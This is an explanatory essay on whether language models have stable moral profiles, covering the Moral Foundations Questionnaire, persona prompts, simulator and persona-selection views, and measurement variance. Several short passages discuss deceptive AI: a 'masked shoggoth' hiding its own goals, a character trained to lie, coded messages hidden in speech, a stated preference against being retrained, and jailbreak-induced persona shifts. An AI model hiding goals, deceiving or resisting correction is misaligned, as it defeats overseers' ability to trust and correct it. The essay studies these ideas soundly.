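# Whether a language model has a stable moral profile that predicts its choices

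## What would it mean for a language model to have a moral profile?

A moral profile is a set of scores for how much weight a respondent gives to each of several moral concerns, such as care for the vulnerable or respect for authority. Psychologists use questionnaires to build these profiles and compare people. Researchers have recently given the same questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and treated the scores as a description of the model. A thirty-item test costs very little to run, and if its scores predict how a model will advise or judge, it could replace a lot of slower testing.

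So far, models' test scores have changed with the instructions around the questions and have poorly predicted what the models go on to do. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality, along with everyday tasks, and found that the scores did not match the models' behavior in those tasks. People disagree about what such results mean. Jung and colleagues blame the tests and ask for new ones made for language models, which assumes that there is something for a better test to measure. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) used tests of personality and risk preference on 56 models and concluded that the profiles come from the tests and are "not properties of the models themselves". They also want tests designed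 for language models, so their conclusion applies to the profiles published so far and leaves open whether a sounder one is possible. Others go further and hold that a model produces many characters and has none of its own.

### How a chat model produces an answer

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it on a large body of text to predict the next token from everything before it. The result is a base model, which continues any document in the same style. Given the start of a sermon, for example, it writes more of the sermon. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model can already serve as a crude assistant. The developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and has the model write the Assistant's next lines. One early version began with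 fourteen sample conversations to set the tone. To turn a base model into a dependable product, developers train it further, reinforcing the replies they like and discouraging the rest until it writes as a helpful Assistant by default. This stage is called post-training. Even after post-training, each reply is still a continuation of the Assistant's side of a dialogue.

Chance enters at every token. The model attaches a number to each possible continuation, and the software converts these numbers into probabilities and draws one continuation, a step known as sampling. A setting called temperature governs how strongly the draw favors the front-runner. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, write this out for a question that wants a rating from 0 to 5. If zₙ is the model's number for the digit n, the probability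 of the rating n at temperature T is

pₙ = exp(zₙ/T) / (exp(z₀/T) + … + exp(z₅/T)).

Suppose a model's score (logit) for the digit 4 is one unit higher than its score for the digit 3. At a temperature of 1, the model answers 4 about 2.7 times as often as 3. At 0.1, the setting in most of their experiments, the ratio is about 22,000 to one, so the model seems firm in its answer even though the difference in scores is the same. We therefore need to know the temperature to judge from repeated answers how strongly a model prefers one.

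The text that precedes the question matters at least as much. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator of a chat service places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight, to set the model's tone, role and limits. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a described character, and can appear in the system prompt or in the user's message. Costa and colleagues began theirs with "You are roleplaying as the following persona:" and added a description and one questionnaire item. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, recommends that its customers assign the model a role in this way, so persona changes occur in ordinary use as well as in experiments.

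### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

The moral test that recurs in these studies is the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (MFQ), which Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek released in its 30-item form in July 2008. For fifteen items, the respondent rates how relevant a consideration is to deciding whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The other fifteen are statements that the respondent rates from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One, paraphrased, is that as a soldier the respondent would carry out an order they thought mistaken, out of duty; a high rating raises the authority score. Each of the five foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity) has six items, three in each half, and its score is the average of the six ratings. Two extra, unscored items are used to identify people who are not paying attention. The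 questionnaire's scoring sheet uses sums instead of averages, so its totals run from 0 to 30 and must be divided by six to get the average.

Costa and colleagues gave the MFQ to 15 models ten times each, without a persona prompt. The table shows some of their results alongside the averages for politically moderate Americans from the questionnaire's scoring sheet.

| Respondent | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
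|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate Americans | 3.37 | 3.42 | 2.67 | 2.75 | 2.10 |
| Average of 15 models | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3.85 | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.13 | 3.52 |

The average model's profile resembles that of American liberals, with higher care and fairness scores than moderates and slightly lower scores on the other foundations. GPT-4.1 shows the same pattern more strongly. The smaller GPT-4.1 Nano has a nearly flat profile, which might reflect an even spread of moral concern or just a tendency to give middling-to-high ratings whatever the question. The MFQ alone cannot separate these two explanations, because a higher rating raises the score on all 30 items.

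### When a score is evidence of a trait

In a weak sense, a model's moral profile is just the record of its answers to moral questions. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) uses "psychological profile" this way, for patterns in questionnaire responses under a fixed way of prompting, and disclaims any psychological trait behind them. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues start from a stronger and more interesting claim in *AI Psychometrics*, an early paper in this line of research. They assume that models acquire traits, "metaphorically speaking", from the human writing in their training text, and that these traits can influence what the models do later.

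A trait is a lasting disposition that appears in many situations, so behavior in one situation helps predict behavior in another. For example, someone who knows from work that a colleague is punctual can guess when she will arrive for dinner. Having a trait in this sense doesn't require feelings or an inner life. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) defines a model's traits by tendencies in its behavior rather than by its internal states, and that is enough to ask whether they predict its choices. By Meyer and colleagues' criterion, a profile that reflects a trait recurs when the items, the framing or the task change.

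Reliability is how much a score stays the same when someone repeats the measurement or changes it trivially. A bathroom scale that shows the same weight every morning is reliable, even if it always reads four kilos too heavy. With human respondents, psychologists also check whether answers to the items on one questionnaire scale rise and fall together. They summarize this with Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient on which 1 is perfect agreement. For the MFQ's five scales, *The Effect of Moral Congruence of Calls to Action*, a protocol for a study of charitable giving, lists values from 0.65 for fairness to 0.84 for purity. The coefficient can mislead with models because, as Meyer and colleagues stress, a respondent who agrees with everything will also produce items that rise and fall together. High reliability therefore doesn't prove that a model has a trait.

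Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts behavior outside the test. A driving exam has predictive validity if people who score higher later have fewer accidents. Jung and colleagues, who call this ecological validity, ranked their models by MFQ score for a given foundation and by how strongly their advice on moral dilemmas favored that foundation, then correlated the two rankings. Because the correlation compares models with each other, it shows whether those with higher care scores give more caring advice, but not how caring any one model is.

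Psychologists distinguish two further kinds of constancy, and *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) applies both to language models. Rank-order stability concerns how people compare with one another: "Does Jack always value Tradition more than Jane does?" Ipsative stability concerns whether Jack himself always values tradition above benevolence. Researchers measure the first by correlating two orderings of people, and the second by correlating two orderings of one person's values. Studies of people compare orderings from two points in time, often years apart, whereas Kovač and colleagues compared orderings after short conversations on different topics, including grammar, chess and jokes. Researchers who give questionnaires to people assume that small talk about chess won't change the respondent's values, but this assumption failed for many of the models tested.

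### Three candidates for the respondent

A person's ratings are clearly their own, but a language model's ratings could be attributed to at least three different things, and "stable" means something different for each.

A moral profile could belong to the trained model, the set of numerical weights that stays the same across users and conversations. The profile would then have to hold across everything those weights can produce. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) records a standing objection that the same model behaves too differently across contexts for any coherent characterization to fit it. A defender can require only that a model keep its position relative to other models as the personas change.

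A moral profile could also belong to the character the model enacts. Marks and colleagues distinguish the Assistant from the language model, much as a reader distinguishes a character in a story from the story's author. On this view, the answers a model gives while playing a soldier are not evidence about the Assistant, and the Assistant's profile is stable if it returns whenever the Assistant is speaking, in a new session or on a new topic. But without an independent way to tell which character is present, a defender of this view can dismiss any awkward result as coming from another character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) offers one possible check, a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks how far it is operating as the Assistant.

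The third candidate is the single conversation. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that a user talks to a virtual entity bound to one thread of conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. On this view, two conversations may differ as two people do, and stability means that the values at the end of a conversation match those at the start. They may not match, since *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) describes some characters that drift gradually away from the default Assistant and others that change abruptly when a user enters a prompt designed to break the model's restrictions.

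Ordinary testing practice is poorly suited to treating a conversation as the respondent. Jung and colleagues, like Costa and colleagues, send each item as a separate query so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. Thirty ratings therefore come from thirty conversations, and no single conversation covers the whole questionnaire. Jung and colleagues treat each model as one individual, which is the usual choice, but concede that it remains unclear whether a model is an individual or a population.

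Whether a moral profile counts as unstable depends on what we take the respondent to be. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) to the same models in six languages and found different apparent profiles. If the respondent is the trained model, this is instability. If the respondent is a character, it is instability only if the Assistant is the same character in each language. If the respondent is the conversation, the differences are between separate respondents and are unsurprising.

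### Large shifts and stable differences together

Some invented numbers show how these meanings come apart. Models A and B take the MFQ many times, both as the Assistant and under a persona prompt that makes them a soldier. Their average scores on two foundations are these:

| Invented scores | Care, as Assistant | Care, as soldier | Authority, as Assistant | Authority, as soldier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
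| Model A | 4.6 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| Model B | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 4.5 |

The soldier persona prompt lowers A's care score by 1.5 points and B's by 1.3, while the two models differ by only 0.4 as Assistants and 0.2 as soldiers. The persona accounts for about 95 percent of the variance among the four care scores and the choice of model for about 4 percent. Each model's care score therefore looks unstable when viewed alone. Yet rank-order stability is perfect, because A scores above B on care in both roles and B scores above A on authority. Ipsative stability fails completely, since each model puts care above authority as the Assistant and authority above care as the soldier. A reader can use the scores to tell which model cares more, but must also know the role to tell what either model cares about most.

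A real test needs many models and many personas, because two models would keep the same order through a change of persona half the time by chance. The gap of 0.2 between the soldiers is also small, a total of just over one rating point across six items, and the random error in an unreliable test would hide it.

### From poor prediction to no profile

A model's questionnaire scores would predict its behavior if the model had a single moral profile, the questionnaire measured that profile, and the behavior studied were a fair sample of what the profile governs. The scores predict the behavior poorly, so at least one of these conditions is false. The skeptical conclusion that the model has no single profile is justified only if we are sure the other two conditions hold.

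*Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* sets out to explain why people's general moral values, which its studies measured with the MFQ and one other questionnaire, are a weak guide to everyday conduct. If poor prediction alone ruled out a moral profile, many people would not have one either, so it would be hasty to conclude on that basis that a language model lacks one.

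So the skeptic has to assume that the test is sound, which is doubtful for the MFQ even among humans. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) used five studies with a total of 11,496 people and found that none of the established models of the questionnaire's structure, including the five-foundation model, fitted the answers adequately. The paper's own better-fitting model has seven foundations, which separate loyalty to clan from loyalty to country, and a general factor for the tendency to agree.

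The skeptic must also assume that the researchers sampled behavior fairly. Jung and colleagues used one kind of task for each test, and for morality it was advice on personal dilemmas. A model might favor authority when it advises a stranger about a manager but not when it grades an essay or runs a business. The skeptic must also assume that the same character filled in the questionnaire and gave the advice, because otherwise the study is comparing two different respondents.

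## Who or what answers the questionnaire?

A model's questionnaire scores and its advice may come from different respondents, depending on what is answering. On the trait view, the trained model answers every time and has its own dispositions. On the simulator view, the model writes what a character suited to the text would write, but has no character of its own. On the persona view, the Assistant answers. Several philosophers instead think the answers come from something that exists only within a single conversation.

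### Traits of the trained model

The trait view starts from Pellert and colleagues' assumption that models acquire traits from human writing. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of this research, describes a "synthetic personality" that nobody programmed and cites reports that it shapes what models do. Researchers in this tradition consider only some human traits suitable for testing in models. Personality and values qualify because they affect users and outputs, but the review mentions an argument against testing for emotional variability, since models lack the biology behind emotions.

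Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, held the trait view to the standards psychologists apply to human tests. They studied 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Their main instrument was a 300-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience). They also used a 44-item questionnaire on the same traits and 11 tests of related characteristics. They presented each item in a separate prompt and took the rating to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer.

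To count as valid, a model's scores had to pass several checks. Scores on items from the same scale had to rise and fall together. Extraversion scores on the long questionnaire had to correlate with those on the short one, and this correlation had to exceed the correlations with the other four traits by at least 0.40 on average. The scores also had to correlate with the 11 outside tests at least as strongly as human scores do. The published version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), reports reliable and valid scores for "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations", with stronger evidence for larger models and for those trained to follow instructions.

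These checks need many respondents, so the researchers simulated them with persona prompts. In each prompt, they told the model to answer in a way that matched one of 50 short self-descriptions, such as one beginning "My favorite food is mushroom ravioli." They combined these descriptions with different wordings of the instructions and rating scales to get 1,250 respondents from each model.

In a human sample, 1,250 rows of answers come from 1,250 people, and differences between the people explain most of the variation. Here one model produced all the rows, and they differ because of the prompts. Suppose a model plays a party host who rates every extraversion item 5 and a hermit who rates every one 1. The items correlate perfectly, and the two questionnaires agree. This shows that the model can keep up a role from one item to the next, but not how extraverted it is without a description.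 Larger and instruction-trained models are likely to be better at following a description, which might also explain their better results.

*Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026), which proposes another way to simulate survey respondents, also cautions against treating the effect of persona prompts as evidence of a valid personality. It accepts that the prompts reliably move scores in the intended direction, but cites findings that scores change when questions are reworded without changing their meaning or when answer options are reordered, and that models lean toward socially desirable answers.

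Serapio-García and colleagues use the descriptions because they can't compute correlations unless the answers vary. The descriptions are also generic ("I like to remodel homes") and name no trait, so the model must infer how such a person would answer. This is a fair defense of the study as a test of how well models emulate people, which is one of its stated aims. In St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, Serapio-García likewise speaks of models that change how they "mimic personality depending on the user". The trait view also requires differences between models that persist when the descriptions change.

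The study does link questionnaire scores to behavior. Prompts built from 104 trait adjectives set a trait to one of nine levels, and the change showed in both the models' scores and the social media posts they wrote. But the prompts shaped both, so someone who already knows that a prompt asked for extreme extraversion learns little more about the posts from the questionnaire.

### A predictor of many characters

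The simulator view is based on what a model needs to do to predict text. Much of a base model's training text consists of people speaking and acting, and what comes next depends on who they are. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job, and David writes a lukewarm one. To predict this passage, a model has to track what each of them wants and knows. A speech by Barack Obama or a quarrel on a web forum has different speakers with different aims. A model that always predicted the words of an average person would do badly on all of these, so training favors a model that infers who is speaking and predicts accordingly.

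We can write this as a weighted sum. If r is a rating and c is a character who might be giving it, then

P(r | text) = Σ P(c | text) × P(r | c, text),

where the sum runs over all the characters that the text leaves possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an 80 percent chance that the respondent is a teacher who rates an authority item 1, and a 20 percent chance that it is an army officer who rates it 5. At a temperature of 1, the model answers 1 four times out of five and 5 otherwise. The average is 1.8, which describes neither character. Now add a sentence about life in the barracks that raises the officer's probability to 98 percent. The average jumps to 4.92, although the model's weights are the same as before.

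At a temperature of 0.1, the original four-to-one preference for the teacher's answer becomes about a million to one. A researcher who repeated the question would almost always get a 1 and could wrongly conclude that the teacher is the only character who might answer.

The same sum shows how a pure simulator could pass a reliability check. If the model's first answer is 5 and stays in the conversation, the officer becomes the likely author of the next answer too. This effect disappears when researchers send each item separately, but it returns if they attach a self-description to every item. The simulator view would therefore also predict the consistent scores that Serapio-García and colleagues found.

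The idea has several sources. In 2022 the computer scientist Jacob Andreas argued that models trained to predict text come to represent the agents behind it. The same year, the pseudonymous writer janus distinguished the model from the characters it generates in the essay *Simulators*. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds then described conversation with a chat model as role play in *Role play with large language models* (2023). Kovač and colleagues similarly write of a "superposition of perspectives". Beckmann and Butlin point out that such accounts can seem to leave no individual to study, because the model is deeply unlike an individual agent and the characters are too fleeting to recognize from one context to the next.

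The main objection is that chat models have a default character that reappears whenever there is no persona prompt. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, replies that developers have simply conditioned the model to predict a conversation between a person and a helpful assistant. Prompting the model to act as a villain immediately inverts its apparent beliefs. Congdon accepts that some preferences persist throughout a model, such as the Claude models' support for animal welfare, but considers them sparse.

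An actor can speak a villain's lines without sharing the villain's values, so the villain example is weaker evidence than it looks. Beckmann and Butlin cite work in which a helpful assistant playing Voldemort refused harmful requests, but a model with a more deeply induced Voldemort persona did not. They therefore distinguish shallow roles from personas, meaning stable sets of dispositions that an observer can recognize again. A questionnaire filled in "as Voldemort" could look much the same in both cases, so a researcher would have to see how the model responds to harmful requests to tell them apart.

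### The Assistant as respondent

Marks and colleagues keep the simulator view's account of base models and add a claim about post-training. Their persona selection model consists of two claims:

1. While learning to predict text, a model learns to simulate many characters based on real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training data.
2. Post-training refines the model's picture of one character, the Assistant, and users then interact mainly with that character.

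This account depends on distinguishing the model from the Assistant. Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing beliefs, goals or values to the model, but think it sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as readers do with Linda and David. They also expect this to help predict the Assistant's behavior. For example, they infer from Claude's preference against answering harmful queries that it would not want developers to retrain it to comply. If they are right, a moral questionnaire without a persona prompt measures the Assistant's values, and a good one should predict what the Assistant does elsewhere.

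They expect post-training to work this way because nearly all the examples are dialogues in which one side could plausibly be a helpful, knowledgeable and ethical person. A base model can already simulate such people, so adjusting one of these simulations is an easier way to fit the examples than learning new goals from scratch. Experiments on how models generalize from further training test this reasoning.

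One weakness of the persona view is that it can accommodate a lot of contrary evidence. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it agreed in its reasoning, told the user that the sum was incorrect, and then reversed itself. People rarely talk like this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray the Assistant and failing, like an actor with inconsistent stage directions. But if every moral inconsistency can count as a poor performance, no set of questionnaire answers could show that the Assistant lacks a moral profile.

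Marks and colleagues would count it as evidence against their view if words in the Assistant's lines served a purpose other than portraying the Assistant, as when an author hides coded messages in a character's speech. They also look for the Assistant in the model's internal activity, where they find many of the same patterns that the model uses for human and fictional characters. They concede that this finding may be biased, because the patterns that current methods can interpret may disproportionately be those left over from the base model.

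### Agency outside the Assistant

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of a chat model's goal-directed behavior, and they describe a spectrum of possibilities. At one end is the "masked shoggoth", a popular image of an alien creature behind a friendly mask. This model has goals of its own, plays the Assistant to serve them, and could stop playing it. At the other end, the model is like an operating system or a simulation engine that runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own. In between, post-training might create a simple "router" that selects which character appears. The router could serve a goal, such as keeping users engaged, that none of the characters has.

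A router that switches a model between characters would be a particular problem for questionnaires. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to have Alice lie, or it could switch to Bob, who can honestly say he doesn't know. Similarly, a model might use one character for moral questionnaires and another for advice. Even if both were sincere and consistent, the scores of one would not predict the choices of the other.

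The evidence so far is mixed. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the usual dialogue formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued with the file's metadata, much as a base model would. They take this as evidence against a strong shoggoth view, because a model with its own goals should also show some sign of them outside the dialogue format.

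In another test, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide the Assistant's task. Heads meant a probability problem, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the text with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions with different tasks, it generally favored the outcome leading to the task Claude prefers, while its base model typically stayed near 50 percent.

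The Assistant's preferences affected the text even though the Assistant wasn't the one speaking. Defenders of the shoggoth view can say that the model itself has come to share those preferences, while defenders of the operating system view can say that the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the model writes. Marks and colleagues do not think the result settles the matter. But either explanation would give the trait view some support. If some of the Assistant's values still affect the answers when a model plays a soldier, differences between models could persist across roles even though the soldier's scores are very different from the Assistant's.

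### The conversation as respondent

Chalmers sets aside whether chat models really have beliefs. In the passages that Congdon quotes, he says that a system has a quasi-belief if an observer can interpret its behavior as that of something with the belief, and he defines quasi-desires the same way. He admits that such states are "cheap", and that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has them. A moral profile made up of quasi-desires would therefore require only behavior that fits the interpretation, not an inner life.

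Chalmers attributes the quasi-beliefs to the conversation thread, which he defines as a series of processing steps, each of which receives the conversation so far from the step before. He rejects the hardware as their holder because different machines may produce successive replies and one machine may serve many users at once. A thread continues even if the service switches models partway through.

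Congdon objects that the notion of a quasi-belief has limited use if a single prompt can invert one. Someone who thinks the respondent is a thread can reply that people change their minds too, and that the same thread can hold different quasi-beliefs before and after the prompt. But the thread would then persist without a stable moral profile, so its scores from before a prompt to play a villain would be a poor guide to its choices afterward.

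Beckmann and Butlin dispute that a thread survives a change of model. A model stores intermediate results for the words it has already processed and uses them as it writes. They cite an experiment in which Claude had to rhyme with "grab it" and formed a representation of "rabbit" before it began the line. If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it would have to compute its own intermediate results from the transcript, and might plan to rhyme with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin would count two minds in such a conversation, while Chalmers counts one interlocutor. Switching also creates a practical problem for researchers who test chat services, because the answers to one questionnaire could come from several models.

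The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2025) considers the persisting companion an illusion, because one reply may come from a data center in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia, with only a transcript connecting them. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, by Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, replies that the character exists in the exchange between user and model. On this view, another copy of the model can continue the exchange as the same character, because the transcript and the model's dispositions together determine how the character behaves.

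Beckmann and Butlin reply to Birch with an experiment on a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to present itself as conscious. They edited the model's stored record of its earlier replies without changing any words, and asked "who are you?" ten times. With the original record, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and with the edited record it called itself a "language model" every time. In this conversation, the character depended on more than the transcript. They call the result preliminary.

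Keeling and Street also consider an objection based on role-playing games. When Roberta plays a ruthless queen in Dungeons & Dragons, the other players can predict her moves from the queen's desires. But they can predict them just as well by thinking about Roberta, which also explains what happens when she steps out of her role. So they needn't suppose that the queen has a mind of her own. A chat character might be like the queen, and the model like Roberta.

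Keeling and Street reply that the model has no unified psychology apart from the character, so there is no Roberta to turn to. They cite the kind of evidence that Marks and colleagues found outside the dialogue format. The coin-flip result weakens this reply, since the model showed preferences when the Assistant wasn't speaking. Keeling and Street also limit their claim to characters with enough detail. If a user writes only "You are a pirate", the instruction may predict the replies as well as any psychology would. The same could be true of a persona prompt that mentions ravioli and a mother who works at a bank.

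Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), find strong evidence that language models represent the world internally, but leave open whether they have stable dispositions to act. They call instability across prompts potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and suggest two replies. One is that each session may create a separate agent, so the agent playing chess on Tuesday has no interest in the poem a different agent wrote on Monday. The other is that there may be a single agent with a constant goal, such as pleasing the user, whose changing answers don't reflect what it believes.

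Neither reply justifies how researchers now use the moral questionnaire. If each session is a new agent, one session's scores needn't apply to the next. If the model tends to give answers that please the user, its ratings reflect what it predicts the user wants to hear. That tendency is a stable disposition, but the care and authority scores do not measure it.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, show how to test for coherence of this kind. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked 16 questions, some about probabilities and some about decisions. They then tried to explain all the answers to a case with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision,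 their equation is

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(z),

where logit(p) is log(p/(1 − p)), and α and β describe how the model responds to that particular question. With α = 0 and β = 2, for example, a belief of 0.7 gives a "yes" about 84 percent of the time.

The test is whether a belief inferred from some answers predicts the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time and explained 60 to 90 percent of the variance. The predictions were much worse for less capable models. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. So a model's answers can have a simple common cause even when no single answer reveals it exactly.

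But these beliefs concern one patient or one game, and the study did not test whether a lasting value stays the same across roles. Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs changed meaningfully as a model reasoned, so separate runs of the same model can end with different beliefs. A moral version of the study would use some of a model's choices to infer how much weight it gives to authority, then predict the rest, first within one conversation and then across personas.

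### What each view predicts

The table compares the views on four kinds of observation. "Default" means no persona prompt. The table omits the common result that default scores return in a new session without the persona prompt, because this result can't distinguish between the views. The weights haven't changed, so the same input should produce the same spread of answers whatever the respondent is.

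Researchers need to change the role between test and task to separate the trait view from the persona view. If models' default scores predict which one defers most to authority when they all play soldiers, that favors the trait view, although leakage from the Assistant persona could produce a weaker version of the same result. Researchers can separate the persona view from the simulator view by keeping the Assistant persona and changing only the topic. The last row assumes a sound questionnaire, since a bad one could fail to predict behavior under any of these views.

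| Observation | Trait view | Simulator view | Persona view | Conversation view | Same prediction, so no decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated identical prompts | Similar scores | Varied scores if the prompt leaves several characters possible; low temperature hides this | Similar scores, belonging to the Assistant | Similar scores, from separate but similar respondents | Similar scores: trait, persona and conversation; at low temperature, all four |
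| Persona prompts | Small shifts, or large ones that keep the models in the same order | Large shifts toward the values of the described character | Large shifts, with traces of the Assistant if it is only acting | Large shifts possible, since a new conversation is a new respondent | Large shifts: simulator, persona and conversation; also trait if the models keep their order |
| Unrelated conversation beforehand | Little change | Change if the topic suggests a different speaker | Little change while the Assistant is speaking | Differences between conversations are possible | Little change: trait and persona. Change: simulator and conversation |
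| Prediction from test to behavior | Scores predict choices across roles | Scores predict choices if test and task suggest the same character | The Assistant's scores predict the Assistant's choices | Scores predict later choices in the same conversation | Success from default test to default task: trait and persona, and simulator if both suggest the same character. Failure across roles: simulator and persona |

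## How much do answers change with wording, order and sampling?

Before asking whose values a questionnaire measures, we need to know how much its scores vary when nothing relevant has changed. A researcher can resend the same prompt, reorder the items, reword them without changing their meaning, or relabel the answer options. As long as the prompt asks the model to play the same character, none of these changes should affect the answers of a respondent with settled values.

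### Running the same prompt again

Random sampling usually changes scores very little. *PTCBENCH* (2026), a test of how context affects models' personality scores, reports minimal variance over five repeated measurements under neutral conditions. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models filled in a clinical questionnaire as patients, and all 50 runs produced the same score for 30 percent of the combinations of item and condition.

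Some of this steadiness can come from a low temperature. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that a model at temperature zero always picks its most likely token. In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) avoid this problem by reading off the probability of each of the six ratings instead of sampling answers. They tested six small models whose weights anyone can download. If a model gives 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.4, its score for the item is 4.4, which is what the average would approach with repeated sampling.

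A model that answers one prompt consistently across runs may still answer differently when the prompt is reworded. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a guide to using language models as raters of language learners, explains that any peculiarity in a model's reaction to one prompt recurs in every run of that prompt.

### Reordering and rewording the questions

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts in experiments called PERSIST. They used the 44-item Big Five questionnaire and the Short Dark Triad, 27 statements that measure manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. Models rated how well each statement applied to them from 1 to 5. The researchers put the items in 250 random orders, wrote 100 paraphrases of each item, and collected over 2 million responses. They set the temperature to zero in most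 experiments, so the differences in responses come mainly from the prompts.

The standard deviation of each item's ratings is roughly how far a typical rating lies from the average. Larger models' ratings varied less, but even models with more than 400 billion parameters (numerical weights) had standard deviations above 0.3. A model that rates an item 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the other has a standard deviation of 0.3. That is modest variation on one item, though a respondent with a fixed opinion would show none.

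Item order matters only because earlier questions and answers stay in the conversation. Sending each item separately, as Jung and colleagues and Costa and colleagues do, removes this effect but not the effect of wording. Keeping earlier answers in the conversation made models below 50 billion parameters much less consistent and the four larger models more consistent. For those four, rewording the items caused more variation than reordering them.

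Reasoning, in which a model writes out its thinking before it answers, generally increased the variability. Tosato and colleagues attribute this to models producing different justifications in different runs, which led to different ratings. They ran these comparisons at a temperature of 0.6, so chance could also affect many more tokens in a long justification than in a single-digit answer.

To test whether models' answers vary because some questions make no sense for them, the researchers rewrote the items that assume a human life. "Is depressed, blue," for instance, became "Focuses on negative aspects." Answers to the new versions were no steadier, which suggests that human subject matter isn't the main cause of the variation. The researchers have not validated the new items, though, and describe this comparison as a preliminary check.

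Tosato and colleagues mention 25 open models in their abstract but list 29 models in their methods section. The figure of 25 matches the list in the preprint, and the published version adds two open GPT-OSS models and two closed Claude models. According to the methods section, the GPT-OSS, Claude and DeepSeek models were used only in the reasoning experiments, which leaves 23 for the comparisons of size, wording and conversation history. The result for models above 400 billion parameters therefore comes from Llama 3.1 405B and perhaps DeepSeek-V3, which appears in the charts despite being excluded in the methods section. The preprint also reports higher figures, which still circulate, with standard deviations above 0.4 and an average shift in scores of 20 percent of the scale from reordering alone.

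### Prompt wording against persona

Whether a standard deviation of 0.3 is large depends on the differences the test is supposed to detect. *The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using the same two questionnaires. The study combined five personas with five versions of each of four parts of the prompt: the persona description, the task instruction, the item, and the answer symbols (such as 1–5, A–E or I–V). This gives 3,125 prompts per item.

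They compared the resulting distributions of answers using Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move along the scale, at minimum, to turn one distribution into the other. If a model always answers 3 to one prompt and always answers 4 to another, the distance is 1. With the persona held fixed, two supposedly equivalent prompts differed on average by between 0.5 and 1.1 scale points, depending on the model. In most models, the instruction and the option symbols affected the answers more than the wording of the item or the persona did.

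The researchers then calculated what they call the artifact share. If A is the sum of the shares of variation that the four prompt parts explain, and P is the share that the choice of persona explains, then

artifact share = A / (A + P).

An artifact share above 50 percent means that the prompt parts together outweigh the persona. Most items in most models exceeded that level. Larger models had lower artifact shares on the Big Five, but some items exceeded 50 percent even at 14 billion parameters. On the Short Dark Triad, the median item had an artifact share of 80 to 100 percent in most models.

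These figures sound worse than they are, because the calculation compares the persona with four other prompt parts combined. If all five had equal effects, the artifact share would be 80 percent. If the persona had twice the effect of each other part, the share would still be 67 percent. The personas are also weak stimuli. One is a 28-year-old who likes yoga, street photography and coding at night, which gives a model little information about how callous she is.

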